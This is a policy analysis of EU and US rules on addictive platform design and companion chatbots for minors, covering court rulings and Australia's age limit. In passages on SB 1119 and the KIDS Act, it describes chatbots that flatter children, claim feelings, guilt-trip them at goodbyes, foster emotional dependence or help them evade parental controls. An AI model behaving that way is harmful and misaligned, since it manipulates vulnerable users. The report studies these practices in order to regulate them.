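Article 14 of the proposed EU KIDS Act would require providers to avoid chatbot features and behaviour that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). This is narrower than the description given by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, who said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors (Euractiv, *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*). A chatbot could still comfort a lonely 15-year-old, for example. The rule would cover both AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use, so Replika and ChatGPT would have the same duties.

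Under Article 14, chatbots also could not, by default, use what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. A social network or game with a built-in chatbot could not activate it automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. Providers would have to assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards.

One drawback of the memory rule is that a chatbot that forgets would be a worse tutor. The safety exception is important because a chatbot should remember if a child mentioned suicide the night before. The evidence that memory creates attachment is also weak, since memory didn't make adults like the chatbot more in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, although liking a chatbot is not the same as depending on it.

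Roeingh notes that Article 14 does not expressly address how developers train a model, even though training can make a chatbot warm and agreeable. This gap may matter less than it seems, because the duty covers the system's behaviour. If a chatbot sent children messages begging them to stay, its provider would be responsible whether that behaviour came from training or from a written persona.

Showing that a design is "likely" to create dependence would be harder. Roeingh gives the example of a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. Each message looks harmless, so the chatbot would pass a test of single replies. A provider would have to simulate weeks of conversation with children of different ages, turning the feature under test on in some runs and off in others. It could then count how often the chatbot claimed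 to be hurt by a goodbye, presented itself as irreplaceable or steered the child away from friends.

Simulations can't show how a person would respond, but a provider could test this by running a trial like that of Kirk and colleagues with its own adult volunteers. In that trial, sadness at parting rose by 6 points out of 100. A regulator would still have to decide whether a rise of that size counts as emotional dependence, and whether a result from adults applies to a 10-year-old.

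Monitoring after release is therefore the most likely way to detect harm that builds up slowly, although it would require companies to analyse children's conversations. The proposal exempts micro and small enterprises from the duty to monitor. The EU usually defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, so the exemption could cover quite a few makers of companion apps.

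### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The DFA would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation. Each member state writes its own law to implement a directive, whereas a regulation applies directly in all of them. The Commission's official reason for the change is to have one set of rules instead of 27. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that enforcement is the more important reason, because the Commission itself can enforce only rules that apply directly. In large cross-border cases, it could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities would have to be able to impose fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

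The traditional test in consumer law is whether a practice led someone to make a decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made. The DFA would explicitly count continuing to use a service as a decision under this test, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A feed that keeps someone scrolling could therefore be unfair even if they never buy anything.

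Article 17 covers addictive design features, which can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off.

The DFA is stricter about other practices. It would ban ten "dark patterns", deceptive designs such as fake notifications and needlessly complicated ways to refuse an offer. Several further bans protect minors in particular:

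- Games could not offer them loot boxes, paid items whose contents are random, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*.
- Influencers could not directly urge them to buy something or to pester their parents for it.
- Traders could not use profiling to target advertisements at them, or to set them personalised prices in ways reasonably likely to cause harm.

The bans on profiling would apply only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor, and traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. A trader that never asks customers' ages could often avoid the bans. Games popular with minors would also have to turn off paid virtual currencies for them unless a parent approved.

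### One autoplay feature, two users

Both proposals define addictive design as design that tends to encourage compulsive or excessive use. They differ in whom they protect and what a company must do about such design. Suppose a video-sharing platform starts the next clip automatically and never pauses.

| User | Main rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-year-old with a mini account | KIDS Act, Article 9 | The platform must not run autoplay without meaningful breaks, and access ends after an hour |
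| An adult who has passed an age check | DFA, Article 17 | Autoplay can stay on until the user turns it off |
| An adult whose age the platform has not established | KIDS Act, by default | The platform must treat the user as a minor and provide breaks |

The 14-year-old would be protected by default, while the adult would have to notice the problem, find the switch and use it. This difference is easier to justify as a judgement about responsibility, since the law usually lets adults take risks from which it protects children. It is harder to justify by how autoplay works, because the best evidence that people use apps more than they plan to comes from adults.

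A film-streaming service that chooses its own catalogue is probably not a video-sharing platform, so Article 9 would not apply to it. A 14-year-old watching one episode after another there would probably have only the DFA's off switch.

### Are the definitions clear enough?

The US technology think tank ITIF (2026) calls addictive design a made-up category. It points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and says there is no clinical evidence that these design features cause addiction. It also argues that a test of "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply equally to books and television.

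ITIF is right about the diagnosis and the lack of clinical evidence on individual features, but neither definition depends on a diagnosis. A company can encourage people to watch longer than they want without making them ill.

The objection is stronger against the word "excessive", because a child can spend four hours a day on a hobby without any loss of control. The Commission could answer much of this objection by defining excessive use as more than people would choose for themselves in advance, or as use that displaces sleep or school. The first test would suit adults better than 13-year-olds, whose views may not be settled, while lost sleep is easier to measure at any age.

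### Do the proposals duplicate the DSA?

*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google and TikTok all argued in the public consultation on the DFA that existing EU law already addresses these harms. The laws do overlap, since TikTok's autoplay could fall under the DSA, the KIDS Act and the DFA at once, and a chatbot inside Instagram could also come under the AI Act. Galissaire warns that this overlap makes coordination between authorities more important, and the KIDS Act calls for such coordination.

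Overlap is a reason to coordinate the rules, but it doesn't show that the new ones are unnecessary. Unlike the DSA, the DFA would apply to any trader with an online interface, and the KIDS Act would clearly cover companion apps. The companies' claim that existing law is sufficient will remain untested until the Commission decides its first DSA cases on feed design.

Besides Article 17, the DFA contains a general ban on interfaces that manipulate users. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights group EDRi, asks whether a company could defend a manipulative feature by pointing out that users can turn it off. Parliament could prevent this by stating that complying with Article 17 is no defence under the general ban.

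### Who has to do the work?

Domínguez de Olazábal mainly criticises the DFA for leaving too much to users. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because of concerns about business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the likely result to cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people came to resent the privacy rules rather than the companies.

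The Commission's consultation provides some support for a stricter rule. Among respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred making such features opt-in. But that figure excludes everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations are not typical of the public.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice to adults, since many like autoplay and some would find it irritating to turn it back on. The switch's usefulness would depend largely on how easy it is to find, and one switch on the main screen could work quite differently from six in separate menus. Most adults in the economists' experiment on app use set themselves limits, but the researchers guided them.

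### Privacy and the right to take part

The KIDS Act would protect children by default, which would lead platforms to check the ages of many adults. A check can reveal a user's identity or require a face scan, and it can wrongly exclude adults who lack the right documents. According to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services*, MEPs have said that age assurance must respect children's rights and privacy, and must not excuse platforms from making their services safe. The exemption for long-standing accounts would spare many older users a check on whether they are at least 15, but newer users would be less likely to avoid one.

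Age limits can also cut children off from friends, information and public debate. EDRi's *How can the EU protect children online*, written before the proposals, contrasts the recent focus on child safety with an earlier EU strategy that gave more weight to digital literacy and children's participation. Under the KIDS Act, a 14-year-old would need a parent's agreement for access. Losing access could be serious for a teenager whose only supportive community is online and whose parents disapprove of it.

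The proposal leaves some ways around this, because children could still use messaging services and watch videos without an account. Eurochild, a children's rights network, calls the KIDS Act a necessary step. It has also welcomed the DFA but says some areas need more scrutiny. Children seem divided. In the European Commission's *Commission survey shows children want better rules to ensure digital fairness* (2026), 48% of almost 5,000 children called for rules on features that keep users online for longer. That question was about design, so the answers don't show how many would accept an age limit.

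### Where Parliament and the Council stand

Both acts were still proposals in early December 2026 and need approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Neither institution had taken a position on the DFA by 12 November, the day after its publication. The Commission has been collecting public feedback on the KIDS Act.

Parliament's earlier votes suggest it may ask for more. In 2025 its consumer protection committee voted 32 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a minimum age of 16 unless parents agree, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. This limit would also have covered AI companions, for which the KIDS Act sets no minimum age. SCL's *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures* reports that the committee also wanted to ban engagement-based recommender systems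 for minors. The full Parliament adopted a resolution on protecting minors online that November, but such resolutions don't bind the Commission.

Governments in the Council could disagree over national age limits. Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that France and Spain are among the countries that have adopted or planned their own restrictions. The KIDS Act would replace differing national rules with a single age, so a government that preferred 16 might have to accept 15.

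The DSA took 22 months from proposal to adoption. At that pace, the EU would adopt the DFA in about September 2028. Companies would then have 12 months before it applied, by which time a child who is 13 today would be about 16.

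## What have US states legislated, and which laws have survived in court?

While the EU debates its proposals, several US states have passed laws on addictive feeds and companion chatbots. Technology companies have challenged many of the feed laws under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Appeals courts have let Florida, Georgia and Ohio restrict minors' accounts, and most of California's limits on personalised feeds have survived so far. But federal judges have blocked a one-hour daily limit in Virginia and warning labels in Colorado. Most of the duties in the strictest chatbot laws take effect in 2027.

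### How courts test these laws

In most of these cases, the parties first dispute whether the law regulates speech or conduct. A ban on selling cigarettes to children regulates conduct, so a court will uphold it if the state had a rational reason for it. If the state instead banned selling them a magazine, it would be regulating speech, even though a sale is also conduct. When a law regulates speech, the court then decides whether it does so because of the speech's content.

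| What the law regulates | Test | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct that expresses nothing | Rational basis | The law has a reasonable link to a legitimate aim |
| Speech, whatever its content | Intermediate scrutiny | The law serves an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and burdens little more speech than it needs to |
| Speech, because of its content | Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling aim and is the least restrictive way to achieve it |

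Few laws survive strict scrutiny. Judges usually accept that protecting children is a compelling aim, but states tend to lose because their laws restrict too much harmless speech or ignore other sources of the same harm.

Evidence of causation also matters more under strict scrutiny. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed a correlation with aggression but did not prove that the games caused it. Much of the research on teenagers and social media is open to the same objection.

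Feeds are harder to classify than video games. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said a platform expresses itself when it ranks and removes posts according to its own content rules, much as a newspaper editor does. It did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, has brought most of the cases against state laws.

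Most rulings so far concern preliminary injunctions, which stop a state from enforcing a law while the case continues. To get one, a company has to show it will probably win, so a judge who refuses an injunction has not declared the law constitutional.

### Parental consent for personalised feeds

California's SB 976, signed in September 2024, forbids platforms to give anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" unless a parent consents. The law defines this as a feed that selects or ranks users' posts based on information about the viewer or their device, so the state doesn't have to prove that a particular feed is addictive. Exceptions include posts from accounts the viewer has asked to see. A 15-year-old without a parent's consent could still have an Instagram account, but not a stream of recommended reels.

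The law also restricts notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. and during school hours, requires protective default settings, and makes companies publish figures about their users. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta’s Sponsored Bill to Protect Children from Social Media Addiction* (2024) presents the consent rule as a way to empower families. The rule would also protect children whose parents do nothing, unlike the parental controls that platforms offer.

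New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed a few months earlier, takes the same approach. Platforms would need a parent's consent to turn on the personalised feed or send notifications overnight. The Associated Press' *California governor signs law to protect children from social media addiction* understated this by describing the act as allowing parents to block algorithmic posts. New York's attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025, including a requirement that platforms offer at least one way to prove age without government identification. The act takes effect 180 days after the attorney general issues the final rules.

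### The Ninth Circuit's ruling on SB 976

NetChoice sued California before SB 976 took effect. In December 2024 Judge Edward Davila blocked the law's rules on notifications and published figures, but not the rest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, then suspended the whole law while it considered NetChoice's appeal. It ruled 3–0 in September 2025, reaching different conclusions about different provisions.

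| Provision | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parental consent for personalised feeds | Not blocked | NetChoice could not bring this claim on its members' behalf |
| Settings that stop strangers seeing or replying to minors' posts | Not blocked | The rule passes intermediate scrutiny |
| Hidden like counts on minors' posts | Blocked | The rule fails strict scrutiny |
| Age checks from January 2027 | Not blocked | The challenge came too early |
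| Limits on notifications, and published figures | Still blocked | The appeal did not disturb Judge Davila's order |

The ruling on feeds mattered most to the companies but settled the least, because the court did not decide whether the consent rule would pass either test. Whether a ranking system is expressive depends on how it works, and each company's system works differently. The court therefore needed evidence from individual companies, and a trade association could not provide it for all of them.

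The rule on strangers applies regardless of what a child posts, so the judges used intermediate scrutiny. It also leaves the child free to post and friends free to reply. By contrast, the law singled out like counts, which are information the platform publishes, so the judges applied strict scrutiny. The state had less restrictive options, such as encouraging platforms to let users hide the counts themselves, as Instagram already does.

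California lost in court on both likes and notifications, which resemble slot machines more closely than ranking does. That is a problem for anyone who wants the law to target the most habit-forming features.

After the ruling, Meta, TikTok and Google sued in their own names. In August 2026 Judge Davila refused to block the feed rule for them too. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, he described personalised feeds as a "mirror" of users' own interests and not as the companies' speech. His decision goes further than the Ninth Circuit's and answers the question the Supreme Court left open in *Moody*, though only at trial-court level.

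The mirror comparison is only partly right, because a feed reflects what a user has watched but the company sets the weights that rank the videos. It's less clear that choosing those weights expresses an opinion, for example when a company raises the weight on viewing time to sell more advertising. TikTok's "dispersion" software, which breaks up runs of similar videos, looks more like an editor's judgement. If courts accept this distinction, the platforms that intervene most to protect users could have the strongest claim to constitutional protection.

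The companies have kept trying to stop California from enforcing the rule. In mid-August, Attorney General Rob Bonta opposed their latest request, arguing that the law "undoubtedly furthers" the state's interest in children's health, according to MediaPost's *California Blasts Platforms' Bid To Block Algo Restrictions* (2026).

### Virginia's one-hour limit

Virginia's SB 854 would have limited under-16s to one hour a day on each social media app from January 2026, unless a parent changed the limit. It would also have required platforms to check or estimate every user's age.

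Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles blocked the law on 27 February 2026. She accepted that Virginia had a compelling interest in protecting children, but found that the law depended on the content of speech and failed strict scrutiny. She found that it was not the least restrictive option, and that it restricted both too much and too little. For example, it exempted video games, which some children also play compulsively. She said the law would also have failed intermediate scrutiny.

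A time limit restricts too much because, after an hour on YouTube, a 15-year-old could no longer watch a chemistry lesson or a stream of recommended clips. California's feed rule leaves both available and changes how the platform chooses what to show next. That should make SB 976 easier to defend, but the two rulings don't prove it, because the Ninth Circuit disposed of the feed claim without applying either test.

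Virginia appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which twice refused to let the state enforce the law during the appeal. The first refusal, in April, was procedural, because the state had not asked the trial judge first. The judges were divided over the second, on 24 August, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026). Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits* reports that at the hearing on 28 October, one judge told the state's lawyer that the law had a "big brother atmosphere". One judge's comments are a weak guide to how a panel will rule.

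### Warning labels

Colorado's HB 24-1136 is less restrictive. It would require platforms to show users under 18 a message about the effects of social media on mental health once they had spent an hour on the service in a day, or if they were using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., but they could then keep scrolling.

A label requirement, though, raises a constitutional problem that a consent rule does not, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. On 6 November 2025, Judge William Martínez ruled that Colorado's label law compelled companies to speak. He applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law.

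States have more freedom to require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts, such as a food's ingredients, than to compel other speech. That exception is hard to apply to social media warning labels because researchers still disagree about how much harm social media causes. Whether a label survives in court could therefore depend on its exact wording.

California's AB 56, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a "black box warning" telling under-18s that social media is associated with significant mental health harms and has not been proven safe for young people. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* (2025) compares it to the warnings on tobacco. The first statement is accurate if "associated" means only "correlated", so California's label may have a better chance in court than one that says social media causes harm. A company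 could argue that most 14-year-olds will read "associated with" as "causes". Minnesota and New York have also passed label laws, and the Colorado ruling gives companies an argument against all three laws, although it doesn't bind judges in other states.

### Restricting accounts

The strictest laws have recently done better in court than the mild ones. In October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida and Georgia, ruled for both states within days of each other.

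Florida's H.B. 3 bars under-14s from holding accounts on social media with addictive features and requires 14- and 15-year-olds to have a parent's consent. A court held that the law does not breach the First Amendment because it does not regulate the content that platforms host, according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026). Two of the law's conditions for covering a platform helped because they don't depend on what posts say: at least 10% of its daily users under 16 must spend an average of two hours or more a day on it, and it must have features such as infinite scroll or autoplay.

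Georgia requires platforms to verify ages and restricts access for under-16s (Reason, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law*, 2026). The state's attorney general called the Eleventh Circuit's decision to reject NetChoice's challenge "a major win for Georgia families" (Manins, *Georgia can limit minors’ social media accounts, judges say*, 2026).

Florida may enforce H.B. 3 but Virginia may not enforce its one-hour limit, even though Florida's law denies a 13-year-old much more access to speech than Virginia's would deny a 15-year-old. The results depend more on how each legislature defined the services it covered and which court hears the case than on how much speech is at stake.

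Ohio won a similar case in the Sixth Circuit in June 2026. In *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment in Sixth Circuit’s Ohio Social Media Ruling*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) accuses the majority of falling for a "moral panic", opening its opinion with alarming stories and ignoring the evidence that complicates them. The criticism is partly fair, because the evidence of average harm is weaker than such stories suggest. It would matter less under intermediate scrutiny, which does not require a state to choose the least restrictive option.

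Masnick traces the Ohio ruling partly to a 2025 Supreme Court decision that let Texas require age checks on pornography sites. That case concerned material that states may already keep from minors, whereas most posts on Instagram are legal for a child to read. The ruling may not be final, because NetChoice has asked for a rehearing, calling it "egregiously wrong", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Seeks New Hearing On Ohio Social Media Law* (2026).

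Other decisions suggest the question is still open. MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026) reports that in late August 2026 an appeals court revived NetChoice's attempt to block Tennessee's law, which requires parental consent for anyone under 18 to open an account. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had let Mississippi enforce a similar law while a challenge continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

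### California's choice between redesign and exclusion

AB 1709, which California enacted on 10 September 2026, combines the two approaches. A social media company must either stop offering under-16s addictive features such as infinite scroll and autoplay or keep under-16s off its platform (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The April 2026 version offered no such choice and would have barred under-16s from having accounts on any covered platform with an addictive feed (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026, *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)*).

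Digital rights groups disagree about the final version of the bill. EPIC, a privacy organisation, opposes banning minors from platforms and says a ban on manipulative features is more constitutionally sound and more likely to protect them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation urged the governor to veto the bill, arguing that it defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to a ban on social media for under-16s.

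Who is right depends on how the companies respond. If Instagram offers 15-year-olds a version without autoplay or endless scrolling, they lose some convenience but can still reach their friends there, whereas they lose the service entirely if Meta decides a second version isn't worth the cost. Meta had agreed to similar changes in a settlement with US states a week before the bill passed, according to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026), so redesign is evidently feasible for at least one large company.

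Meta, TikTok and Google have asked a federal court to block California's new teen social media law before it takes effect in January (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). The Florida ruling may help California, but it does not bind judges there.

### Age-appropriate design codes

A design code sets general duties for any service children are likely to use, instead of naming specific features. California passed the first American one in 2022, modelled on a British code. It required companies to set strong privacy defaults and to report on the risks their services posed to children, including exposure to harmful content. Maryland, Nebraska and Vermont have since passed their own.

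In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked California's reporting duty. It found that the state was probably violating the First Amendment by making companies give opinions on what might harm children and pressing them to suppress that material. A trial judge blocked the whole code in March 2025. California has kept legislating. One of the laws signed in September 2026 stops businesses from requiring children to hand over data to use services "likely to be accessed by children", according to DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site.

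After the 2024 ruling, a US state that copied Article 34 of the DSA would probably face a First Amendment challenge. The article's duty to assess risks covers those from lawful content, even though it bans nothing. The EU's case against TikTok's design rests on that duty.

### The first chatbot laws

The first laws on companion chatbots mainly require disclosure and a response to users in crisis. New York's law took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) summarises SB 243 as part of its analysis of SB 1119, a later and much stricter law. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains the full text of the later law.

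| | New York's 2025 law | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users at the start, and every three hours, that they are not talking to a person | Tell users if they could be misled; always tell known minors | Tell children in suitable language, and repeat it in long conversations |
| Crisis response | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help | Have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, and refer users to help | Also alert a linked parent or connect the child to a helpline if the threat is credible and imminent |
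| Breaks | None | Remind known minors every three hours | By default, one hour per session and two hours a day |
| Sexual content | None | Prevent sexually explicit material for known minors | Prevent obscene content and any expression of romantic interest |
| Engagement techniques | None | None | Prevent a list of techniques, and turn off memory and push notifications by default |
| Who may sue | Attorney general | Anyone injured by a breach | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm, or their parents |

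An important difference between California's and New York's early laws is whether people can sue companies under them. According to LegiList's *SB 243*, a person can sue in California if they suffer "injury in fact" because a company did not comply. In New York, a family would have to persuade the attorney general to act or find another legal claim.

### Adam's Law

SB 1119 is also known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, the Californian teenager who died in 2025. It passed its final Senate vote 39 to 0, and OpenAI supported it. The law applies to companion chatbots, but California's definition covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so a general-purpose chatbot can qualify.

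A company must either find out users' ages or give everyone the protections for children. Before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, it must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

The law allows only a parent to change the time limits. A 17-year-old whose account is not linked to a parent's would have to stop after two hours a day, whatever age the company's software estimates them to be. The limit covers all the chatbots that one company controls, but the teenager could continue on another company's app. Nobody in the trial by MIT and OpenAI averaged close to two hours a day, so the cap would probably affect only unusually heavy users, although the trial's participants were adults.

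The list of engagement techniques is the closest any of these laws comes to addressing what researchers have found in chatbots. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- claiming a special understanding of the child
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
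- flattering the child excessively
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- helping the child to hide their use or get around parental controls

A companion that made a child feel guilty for saying goodbye would probably fall under the first item. It is less clear whether the list covers a chatbot that says it has one more thing to tell the child, which was the tactic that worked best on adults. An ordinary follow-up question at the end of a reply would be even harder to fit under the list. Because the law requires only "reasonable measures", one bad reply would not necessarily be a breach.

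Under the crisis rule, a company whose chatbot detects a threat of self-harm must either alert a parent whose account is linked or give the child direct access to a crisis line. It must not alert a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. Some accounts make the rule sound stricter, such as Lecher's report that the company must alert parents. If the company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

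Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who sues over emotional harm must show serious emotional distress, which excludes many cases of mild dependence. Independent auditors must check compliance by 2029, and every two years after that, but companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most makers of specialised companion apps, including some whose apps performed worst in tests for manipulative replies when users say goodbye.

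The timetable also appears to leave a six-month gap in the protections for minors. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so SB 1119 would delete SB 243's special duties towards known minors before the main replacement duties begin on 1 July 2027. Unless another law covers the first half of 2027, companion apps would not have to give a 14-year-old break reminders or withhold sexually explicit material from them during that period. The crisis protocol would still apply.

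### New York's twelve bans

A second New York law, signed on 28 October 2026, bans companion chatbots from using 12 categories of "unsafe" features with anyone under 18. These include suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with emotions or has a relationship with the child, using flattery, encouraging secrecy and sending sexually explicit material, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

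Companies must offer several ways to check age, including at least one that does not require government identification, and must delete the data afterwards. The attorney general enforces the law. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse the categories are so broad that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. Telling a child "well done, that's a great essay" could be encouragement or flattery. California limits its equivalent rule to praise "disproportionate to the context", which is still vague but gives courts a standard to apply. New York's bans are simpler to enforce when a breach is obvious, though, because the state doesn't have to examine a company's risk assessments first.

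New York's approach may also be more exposed to a First Amendment challenge. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. If they are, a court could apply strict scrutiny to a ban on flattery or claims of emotion, because the ban depends on what the chatbot says. California's list would have the same problem. The state's time limits would not depend on what the chatbot says, but Virginia's experience suggests they could be vulnerable for restricting too much.

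LaCasse reports that 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, most recently Hawaii. DanvilleSanRamon reports that California will impose a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16.

### Which laws are in force in December 2026?

| Law | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| California SB 976, feeds | A judge refused to block it in August 2026; the companies sought a further order |
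| California SB 976, like counts and notifications | Blocked |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Begins 180 days after final rules |
| Virginia SB 854, one-hour limit | Blocked; appeal heard in October 2026 |
| Colorado HB 24-1136, warning labels | Blocked in November 2025 |
| Florida and Georgia, account limits | Enforceable since October 2026 |
| Ohio, account limits | Upheld in June 2026; NetChoice sought a rehearing |
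| Tennessee, parental consent | Challenge revived in August 2026 |
| California AB 1709, addictive features | Due in January 2027; companies have sued |
| California AB 56, warning labels | Due in January 2027 |
| California SB 243 and New York's 2025 chatbot law | In force |
| New York's 2026 chatbot law | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Main duties due on 1 July 2027 |

An American teenager's protection currently depends heavily on where they live. A 13-year-old in Florida can't legally hold an account on a covered platform, while one in Virginia can spend as much time on it as their parents allow.

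### Federal action

Congress could replace these differing rules with a single standard, but ABC News reported in October 2026 that Congress was doing little to regulate AI. One bill, the GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered companies including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character.AI to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry imposes no new duties, but the FTC can use what it learns in later cases. Attempts to override state law have so far focused on AI, not feeds. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice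 Department to challenge state AI laws and called for a federal law that would replace them but leave state child-safety laws alone. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies that want to escape California's or New York's chatbot rules would need Congress or a court to act.

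## Do age limits, time limits and design changes reduce use or harm?

Many of the new European and American rules have not taken effect or are held up by lawsuits, so the best evidence on age limits comes from Australia. In December 2025 it became the first country to ban under-16s from holding social media accounts. Three months later most Australian children were still using the restricted platforms, and their average wellbeing had not changed. Because the ban barely reduced use, the wellbeing result doesn't show whether reducing use would help.

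### Did Australia's age limit reduce use?

The Australian law covers ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, but not messaging services or online games. Companies must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts, and risk fines of up to A$49.5 million if they don't. Children and parents face no penalty, and parents can't opt their children out.

Platforms in Australia restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. The Australian Government put the total at 5 million by early March. Meta alone removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). But the regulator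 stressed that its totals count accounts, not children, Mediaweek (2026) reports. One child may have had accounts on several platforms and may have opened new ones after the removals.

Surveys of children are more informative. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026.

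| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Had used Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted | 16.6% | 21.8% |

The share of children with an account fell by a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only a twentieth. Much of the difference comes from children who can watch YouTube or TikTok without logging in, or who borrow someone else's account. About 13% of the children had an account before the law but not afterwards, and most of them kept using the platforms. A child who watches without an account may get a less personalised feed, but loses any protections the platform attaches to teenagers' accounts.

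Children mostly kept their accounts because nobody challenged them. Half of those who still had an account said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had one that listed their age as 16 or over. Only 7% said they had used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, and 11% had help from a parent. The regulator's compliance report, eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), found that some platforms let under-16s repeat the same age check until they passed. So the survey is better evidence about weak enforcement than about what a well-enforced limit would do.

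Two independent studies from the same months also found widespread use. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over, who should be alike except that the law covers only the younger group. The design is strong in principle, but only 87 participants were close enough to their 16th birthday to be included in the main comparison of daily use. The estimated difference was 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83. That range covers almost any effect the law could have had, so the study can't show that the law failed.

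The raw figures from Barnes and colleagues may show a modest effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the law reduced daily use among the younger group by 18 percentage points. That assumption is doubtful for teenagers of different ages, and the researchers hadn't planned to test the law's effect this way. Daily use also hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds, whom the law covers too.

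In the other study, a team led by Leonardo Bursztyn surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18. BFI's *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a research brief from the University of Chicago, reports that 63.8% of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a platform banned for under-16s in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. Some of that gap would exist without the law, because younger teenagers generally use social media less.

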